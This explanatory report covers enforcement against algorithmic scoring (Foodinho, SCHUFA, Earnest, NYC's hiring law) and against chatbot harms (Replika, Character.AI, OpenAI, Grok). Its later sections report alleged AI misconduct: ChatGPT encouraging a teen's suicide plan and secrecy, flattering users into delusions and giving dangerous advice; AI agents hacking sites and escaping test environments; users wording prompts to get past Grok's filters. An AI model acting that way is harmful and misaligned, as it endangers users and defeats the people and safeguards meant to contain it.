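Even someone who suspects bias can rarely prove it. Bias is usually a difference between groups, so detecting it means comparing the results of hundreds or thousands of people. The company has those records, but applicants usually see only their own result. Regulators can demand the records, so people with low scores need regulators more than a dishonest advertiser's customers do.

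### How Foodinho ranked its riders

Foodinho, which delivers meals in Italy for the Spanish group Glovo, gave each rider an "excellence" score. Riders with high scores got first choice of working hours. Inside Privacy's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms* explains that a formula calculated the score mostly from delivery rates and feedback from customers and business partners. Bad feedback counted more than good, and missing delivery targets counted against riders. Another system, Jarvis, assigned orders automatically, using each rider's location and vehicle and each order's addresses.

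Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), the Garante found that the company had not properly explained the order system to its 19,000 riders or made sure its automatic ratings were correct. Riders also had no way to challenge a decision, even one that excluded them from taking orders.

That last failure broke Article 22 of the GDPR. A company that lets software alone make important decisions about people must generally let them ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. The Garante gave Foodinho 150 days to make changes. It also told the company to check both systems for discrimination and to prevent misuse of customer feedback. That feedback made up 20% of the score, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. The demand was sensible because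 the formula treats a low rating given to a rider for being foreign the same way as a complaint about the service.

On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million over the data of about 35,000 riders. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the same paragraph of Article 22 among the breaches. MLex's *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (2024) reports that the company had tracked riders' locations outside working hours, used their biometric data and passed data to third parties without telling them. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that the Garante had to repeat its demand about customer feedback.

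The first order had therefore not secured the riders' right to contest decisions. The second fine was only slightly higher per rider, at about €143 compared with €137 in 2021. Foodinho said it would not contest the new measures and would pay the fine "in reduced form", according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. If that meant the usual half, the company paid slightly less the second time. It also got 90 more days to comply.

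### When a credit score counts as a decision

Foodinho both calculated the scores and acted on them. In lending, one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan, so each could claim that Article 22 did not apply to it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are made by software alone and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

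On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where one company had scored a loan applicant and another had refused the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given the lender a poor score before the refusal. It told the applicant the score and roughly how its method worked, but called the weight of each factor a trade secret. It also argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision.

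The court disagreed. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, so the agency needs one of the three justifications. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not be required to explain it.

The weak point in the test is the phrase "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, so the judges did not need to say how much less reliance on the score would be enough. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several may fall outside the rule, and so may a company that has an employee approve each result. A regulator has to investigate to find out whether that employee ever disagrees with the software.

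A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision.

The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain clearly to the customer which data it had used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. One acceptable method is to show how different data would have changed the result. A firm might tell a customer that they scored 540 but needed 600, and that two years at the same address instead of six months would have raised their score to 610.

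A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure. A company can therefore no longer refuse disclosure simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had done.

Still, an explanation of one person's score cannot show how scoring affects a group. The customer in the example learns that a recent move counted against her, but not whether the same factor puts most recent immigrants below 600.

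### Nationality in the Dutch benefits system

The Dutch data protection authority acted against the country's tax administration, which pays childcare benefits, without needing Article 22. For years the administration had recorded whether Dutch applicants held a second nationality. It used this information to assess claims, fight organised fraud and automatically sort applications by risk. It should have deleted the data in January 2014, but more than 1.4 million people were still registered as dual nationals in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

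In December 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. It argued mainly that the administration had no legal basis to process the data because it did not need them for any of these purposes. It also called the processing discriminatory. The authority did not have to prove that any particular parent had lost money because of a second passport, which would have been much harder. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* noted that the authority considered the breach severe enough to exceed its own guideline, which normally capped such fines at €1 million.

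In April 2022, the Dutch privacy watchdog fined the tax office a second time, for €3.7 million, over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) reported that the list held 270,000 names, including children's. The tax office often had people's details wrong and had told staff to consider nationality and appearance when judging fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The fine was larger than the first because the list covered more people than the childcare case, according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

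The government did not oppose the first fine, so there was no long appeal. But both fines mostly moved public money between parts of the state. Journalists had already ended the use of the fraud list by exposing it in 2020, and the government had resigned over the benefits scandal in early 2021. Parents' compensation came from a separate state scheme.

These cases were also fairly easy legally, because the administration had kept a database field it had no reason to keep. A score is harder to object to when each piece of data behind it looks relevant.

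### Earnest and the default rate of your college

Earnest, an American company, issues and refinances student loans. Its software could produce a racial gap without data on applicants' race. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed in court, some applicants failed at an initial screening or a "quick decline" stage. The others got a risk score, which was used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate.

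Until September 2017 the refinancing score included the Cohort Default Rate, a government measure of how often a college's former students fail to repay their loans. Even a careful borrower therefore lost points when others from the same college defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. US lawyers call this disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

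Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, which gives permanent residence, before looking at whether they could repay. Until 2018, staff could override the software with no written policy on when to do so. Earnest designed a later model partly to copy the earlier decisions, including those the attorney general considered arbitrary.

Federal law requires a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses credit. At Earnest, employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times lacked some of the factors the model used, including the default rate of the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, they picked another one. Sometimes the software gave no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why it had refused the loan without being able to see how the model had reached its result. The explanation applicants received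 could therefore be false, and they had no way to check it.

The attorney general combined two older laws: the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and the state's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. She also treated Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact as unfair. The FTC had made a similar argument about Rite Aid's untested face recognition.

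Earnest denied the allegations but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. It may no longer use a college's default rate or ranking in its models, or automatically refuse people without a green card. It must test its models every year, keep records of how each one works, use methods that make them interpretable, and check that the reasons it gives for refusals are accurate. It must report to the attorney general after an initial review and then annually for three years.

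These terms go further than those in the FTC's advertising cases, because they change how the product works and not only how the company describes it. They offer less to past applicants, because the attorney general can spend the settlement money on any lawful purpose and Earnest does not have to reconsider anyone it refused. The company had stopped using the default rate almost eight years before it settled.

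### What Washington withdrew

FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest case as an example of states acting after "scaled-back federal enforcement". Federal agencies had previously done a lot to explain how old laws applied to scoring software.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that they must give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their models were too complex to explain easily. In October 2024 it added that employers who buy worker scores from outside firms may have to follow the federal law on background reports. Employers would then need a worker's consent to get a report, and the worker could dispute mistakes in it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, warned employers in 2023 that they could be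 liable for biased hiring software even if another company had built it.

The employment commission removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. In April President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, and in May the consumer finance bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the one on worker scores. In November the bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact under its credit discrimination rule.

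Statutes remain in force when agencies withdraw their guidance. Congress wrote the duty to explain credit refusals into law, so a lender that copies Earnest's drop-down menu still breaks the law. Congress also added disparate impact to the main job discrimination law in 1991, and applicants can sue without waiting for an agency. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, persuaded a federal judge in May 2025 to let older applicants join his age discrimination claim. States can also use their own consumer laws. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the default rate was unfair under state law as well as discriminatory under federal law, so part of its case did not depend on the federal rule.

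The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's retreat leaves job applicants worse off than borrowers. Borrowers who are denied credit have a federal right to be told why, but job applicants who get no reply generally don't, unless the employer relied on a background report. The bureau has withdrawn the document that applied the rules for background reports to algorithmic scores.

### New York City's hiring law

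New York City tried to expose bias in hiring and promotion software through Local Law 144, which its council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

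The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group (30%) and 30 of 150 from another (20%), the second group's impact ratio is about 0.67.

- First group: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Second group: 30 / 150 = 20%
- Impact ratio for the second group: 20% / 30% = 0.67

An equal rate would have meant selecting 45 people from the second group, or 15 more. AI Audits USA's *Independent AEDT bias audit*, a page by a company that sells these audits, notes that a ratio below 0.80 falls short of the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing federal test for signs of discrimination. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications that matter for the job. A tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could also score well, because the audit covers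 only sex, race and ethnicity.

Local Law 144 requires an employer with a ratio of 0.67 to publish it, but not to stop using the tool. The law relies on embarrassment and the risk that somebody will use the figure in a discrimination case. Employers therefore have a good reason to decide that the law does not cover them, and the city's rules make this easy. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion, so a company that says it gives interviews more weight needs no audit.

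*Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use scoring software or might have decided that the law did not cover its software.

### What the state auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that time, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate.

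Many candidates would not have known about the tools, and those who tried to complain would have struggled to get through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. Overall compliance may be worse, because researchers and campaigners had picked these companies for having published an audit, so the sample excluded employers that had ignored the law completely.

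Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had explained the reasons to the city council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. The city's technology office could have helped, but the department hardly used it.

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consultancy that sells bias audits. It promised clearer instructions for complaints and more thorough reviews. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread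 non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had barely looked for any.

Enforcement may now improve. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Lina Khan, took over New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first actions, which concerned delivery workers' pay and illegal job placement fees, but none under Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools.

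Other legislators have moved away from New York's model. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the state has postponed its detailed rules on those notices. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not audits. Colorado's AI statute and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also cover hiring software. Illinois deals most simply with the problem of the 0.67 ratio, because an employer there can be liable for a discriminatory result and not just for failing to publish it. But a rejected applicant or the state still has to obtain the figures that show the discrimination.

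## Chatbots that harm the people who use them

A chatbot can harm the person talking to it even if nobody has leaked any data or lied about the product. It may encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, agree with an adult's delusions or recommend a dangerous mix of drugs. Such harm is easier to trace than the harm from a biased credit score, because there is usually a transcript. But regulators have proved very little of what they allege. Italy has fined the maker of one companion chatbot under privacy law, while lawsuits by nine American states against OpenAI are still at an early stage.

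### Replika

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017. Users design an avatar and talk to it, and Luka marketed this "virtual friend" as good for their emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to suspend the service in Italy because of the risks to children. The Garante took similar action against ChatGPT the following month.

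The Garante issued its final decision in April 2025 and fined Luka €5 million. According to Datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, when the Garante stepped in, Luka had not chosen a legal basis for processing people's data, its privacy policy was defective in several ways, and it did not check anyone's age, although it said that minors could not use the service.

The Garante found much the same failures at OpenAI, and they would have been breaches whatever Replika discussed with its users. The Garante was worried about what children might hear from the chatbot, but the GDPR has no rule on how a chatbot should treat a vulnerable user, so the authority could address the danger only indirectly, by making Luka keep children out. Adults who had become dependent on Replika could expect little more than a clearer privacy policy.

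Even the age checks Luka introduced were only a partial success, because two years later the Garante still found them deficient in several respects and ordered the company to comply. It also reserved the right to examine separately whether Luka had a legal basis at every stage of the AI system's life, according to the EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*.

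### Snapchat's My AI

In 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. That October the UK's ICO said in a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had carried out a more thorough assessment. The ICO got the better privacy assessment it wanted, but it had not sought to improve the advice that My AI gave teenagers.

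In January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the US Justice Department, citing risks and harms to young users. It did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not see the specific allegations. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed the referral and argued that the complaint conflicted with the constitutional right to free speech. He became chairman within days. The Justice Department had not brought a public case by June 2025, when Utah sued Snap, partly over My AI.

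### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025, under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported that the agency wanted to know how the companies test and monitor their chatbots and what they do to limit use by minors. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* listed more specific questions, such as how long people of different ages spend with the chatbots, which characters are most popular, and how common sexual conversations with minors are.

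These orders let the FTC conduct a broad study without pursuing a specific enforcement action, as Lennett (2025) explained in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The companies must answer, but the FTC is not accusing them of anything. In an investigation, its lawyers look for violations by particular companies and may file a complaint. The FTC can use a study to choose its next targets, but not to make Snap change My AI or compensate a family.

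Studies can also be slow. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Chatbots from September 2025 will be obsolete after that much time.

The FTC's questions are still worth asking, because only the companies know how often children have sexual conversations with chatbots. Meta and OpenAI had already announced new restrictions on conversations about suicide the week before the orders, according to Stocktwits. But the FTC deserves little credit for OpenAI's decision, because the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company in August.

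### Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had designed the service to keep him talking. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle her case and several similar cases brought by other families. Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, also agreed to the settlements.

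Character Technologies had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, without an order from any regulator. That was a much bigger change to the product than the ICO had obtained from Snap, and it was probably due largely to the families' lawsuits.

States also took up the issue. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described the case as a template because other states could adapt its arguments to their own consumer and privacy laws. Forty-two attorneys general had already written to the makers of Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and other chatbots to demand more testing and better safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

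### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man who had opened fire at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's announcement. On 1 June he filed a separate civil suit, mostly under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general law whose tests for deception and unfairness are close to those of Section 5.

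In its complaint, Florida says OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and advertised it for uses ranging from running a farm to managing one's health. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

Florida's complaint also describes several deaths. Sam Nelson, a teenager in Texas, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine an anti-anxiety drug with a herbal supplement. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025, had long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and Florida alleges that it helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family find out. The Florida State gunman, who killed two people and injured six, had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest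 and how to operate his gun. Florida bases its claims about the two teenagers on allegations in their families' lawsuits.

| Claim under the state's consumer law | What OpenAI allegedly did |
|---|---|
| Deception | Called ChatGPT safe, reliable and properly tested, and did not warn of its dangers |
| Unfairness | Caused substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid |
| Unconscionable practices | Offered a dangerous product to children on take-it-or-leave-it terms |
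| Unfairness to young children | Collected data from under-13s without their parents' consent |

The ten counts also include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly chose which features to release.

The deception claim looks strongest. A parent may well take a promise of safety for teenagers seriously, and OpenAI's own records should show what it knew when it made that promise. Florida's argument that ChatGPT deceives people by using words like "I" is much weaker, since most adults know they are talking to a machine.

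Some of the research cited in the complaint is also less damaging than it looks. The evidence of addiction among teenagers comes from a study of companion chatbots, which are a different kind of product. Another study found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but lonely people may choose to use it more.

Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The FTC could not get any penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

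### The request to stop new models

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court because the state had cited the federal law on children's online privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent this by stating that it was bringing no federal claims and was citing the law only as a standard. After the parties spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case, the federal court sent it back in September because it lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

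On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. He also asked the court to restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. He argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have called for limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

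Much of the new evidence is about AI agents, not conversations. Uthmeier cited a hack of Hugging Face by AI agents, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. He also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI had by then announced a pause in training its most capable models.

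This evidence does little to support the request, because Uthmeier sued under a consumer protection law, and an agent that breaks into an Australian website has not misled or injured a ChatGPT user in Florida. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT is much more closely connected to the harms in the complaint. A judge could grant that request, or order OpenAI to stop promising safety, without deciding how a California company may develop its next model.

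OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The court was still considering the motion when Digital Policy Alert last updated *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its Chief Executive Officer* (2026).

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

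Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so the group looks less bipartisan than the 42 who took on Meta in 2023, though that does not make its claims wrong. New York and California, both led by Democrats, are leading a broader investigation of OpenAI, and New York has issued a subpoena about the company's advertising, handling of health data and treatment of minors and older people (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*). OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

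OpenAI has some reason to settle. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) noted that the cases came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Separate lawsuits also mean OpenAI could win in Kansas and still lose in Iowa. But with separate lawsuits, each state has to do much of the same work, as the European authorities did with Clearview AI.

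OpenAI has pointed to its parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and ChatGPT for Teens, a more protective version it introduced in August 2026. These measures may well help, and OpenAI adopted them without a court order. Florida objects that the parental controls work only if a child's account is linked to a parent's, which OpenAI does not require. A teenager who wants to hide his conversations can avoid linking the accounts.

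### Speech, products and causes

Chatbot makers argue that their products' answers are speech protected by the US Constitution. Character Technologies used this defence when Megan Garcia sued it. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She let most of the case continue. The widow of a man who died in the Florida State shooting has argued in federal court that free speech protections do not cover OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

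The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, even if courts decide that it protects chatbots' answers. Florida's deception claim is therefore fairly safe from a free-speech defence. Its request about first-person language is more vulnerable, because a court would be telling OpenAI which words its chatbot may use.

Companies also argue that a chatbot is not a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. In 1991 a federal appeal court refused to apply that rule to the publisher of a mushroom guide, whose readers had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms they picked. The court considered the book a product, but not the ideas in it. Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained about the ideas the chatbot expressed.

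The argument is little help against a state's consumer protection claims. Florida's law covers services and any other "thing of value", so the state can win those claims without proving that ChatGPT is a product.

Causation is harder to prove. Courts have often treated suicide, or a crime by someone else, as an independent act that breaks the link between a company's conduct and a death. In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if a transcript shows that ChatGPT encouraged someone, it can't show what that person would have done without it.

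A state can avoid much of the dispute over causation by focusing on deception, because it then has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead reasonable consumers, not that they caused a particular death. An unfairness claim requires an injury, so causation would still be disputed.

Conway's ruling is useful to other plaintiffs, but it only allowed Garcia's lawsuit to continue. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether Character.AI contributed to her son's death. The September ruling in Florida's case decided only which court had jurisdiction. The states therefore have a plausible legal theory and some shocking transcripts, but they have not yet shown that general consumer law can make a company liable for what its chatbot tells people.

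### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had started earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The day before the confirmation, technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

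On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to compel senior executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations, according to a person familiar with the case. This is more serious than the 2025 study because the agency uses such demands to gather evidence for possible litigation, though it has not charged either company.

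The request for marketing materials suggests deception as one possible theory. The FTC could allege it if a company told customers that it tested its agents in a secure environment, but its internal reports show that the agents kept getting out. This would be a more complicated version of the Workado case, in which the agency compared advertised accuracy with test results. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers' decisions, which is easier for a business choosing an agent to handle its accounts than for somebody who uses ChatGPT to plan dinner.

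To show unfairness, the FTC would not need to prove that a developer made a false promise. The agency has long argued that a company acts unfairly if it fails to take reasonable steps to protect people's data. In 2015 an appeal court let it use that theory against the hotel group Wyndham, after hackers stole customers' payment details. The FTC could similarly argue that a developer must take reasonable steps to contain its agents. People whose data an agent exposes cannot avoid the injury, and the developer gains little from weak safeguards beyond saving time and money.

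This theory avoids the main objection to the Rytr case, because the agents belonged to the developer and no customer was misusing them. But the FTC would need to find consumers whom the agents had injured or were likely to injure, and many of the incidents involved unreleased models that no consumer had bought. A business such as Hugging Face may have suffered most of the damage itself. The present FTC rejected a prediction of likely harm in the Rytr case, so relying on one here would be inconsistent.

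The agency would also have to write a precise order. In 2018 another appeal court threw out an FTC data security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order to keep AI agents "safe" could fail for the same reason. The tests and deadlines in the Rite Aid order would be a better model.

State attorneys general are pursuing the same incidents. A coalition that includes Pennsylvania has told OpenAI in a letter that the company's security breach may have violated state and federal consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

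## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began telling its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, many of them women and some of them children. At least six authorities in Europe and North America had opened formal cases by mid-February 2026. By early December 2026, only one of them had announced a finding: Canada's privacy commissioner, who cannot issue orders or fines. A Dutch court ordered the companies behind X and Grok to stop in March 2026, after a nonprofit sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

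### How the images spread

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs X. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned both since February 2026, and xAI now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out three ways to reach Grok:

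- Grok on X, a chatbot inside the social network, which X Corp. provides;
- the @Grok account, which xAI runs and which replies when somebody tags it in a thread on X;
- the standalone Grok app and website, which xAI runs and which people can use without X.

When @Grok replies in a public thread, anyone can see the picture. Pictures from the other two stay private unless the user shares a link. This difference later determined what some regulators could investigate.

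Grok has been able to create images since August 2024, and people could edit pictures through the @Grok account from about April 2025. In July 2025 xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a real person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to the Grok website, where they could alter the picture and post the result back on X.

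Within days, some users had found indirect wording that got past Grok's filters. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, and the companies began to investigate.

Nobody knows how many sexualised images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave a lower figure of 1.8 million for roughly the same period, and a rate of over 6,000 an hour. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 400 (2%) showed somebody who appeared to be 18 or younger. Some of the adults may have been invented or have consented, so the AI Forensics figures are not a count of victims.

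The companies' figures are much less useful. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but that number depends on users finding and reporting them. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in its standalone app. The commissioner did not endorse any estimate, and did not need to, because the companies did not deny that the images existed.

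### The Canadian finding

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, opened his investigation on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June, 147 days later. He had clear authority over the two American companies, X and xAI. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million, and both sold subscriptions there. Unlike Clearview AI in Britain, they had not left the market.

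Canada's law defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". The commissioner held that a fake nude of a real person meets this definition because the image appears to be about that person, even though it is inaccurate. A company might object that the image reveals nothing true about the person's body, but the commissioner must be right, because the image does its damage only if viewers recognise the face.

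The companies therefore needed consent. Under the commissioner's guidelines, consent must generally be express if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. The commissioner found that all three applied. Sexual images are sensitive even when they are fake. People who post a holiday photograph do not expect a stranger to turn it into pornography, and the person pictured may not be the one who posted it. Possible harms include blackmail and losing a job. Neither company had any process for obtaining consent.

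X Corp. and xAI replied that users were responsible. They said the person who typed the prompt collected and used the information, and did so for personal or artistic purposes that the law does not regulate. This was a serious argument, because @Grok generates undressed images of people only when users request them.

The commissioner rejected this argument, partly by quoting the companies' own privacy policies. According to xAI's policy, it collects users' prompts, the pictures they upload and the answers Grok generates. The two companies had also built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. A user may also be to blame, but the company still has a duty to get consent.

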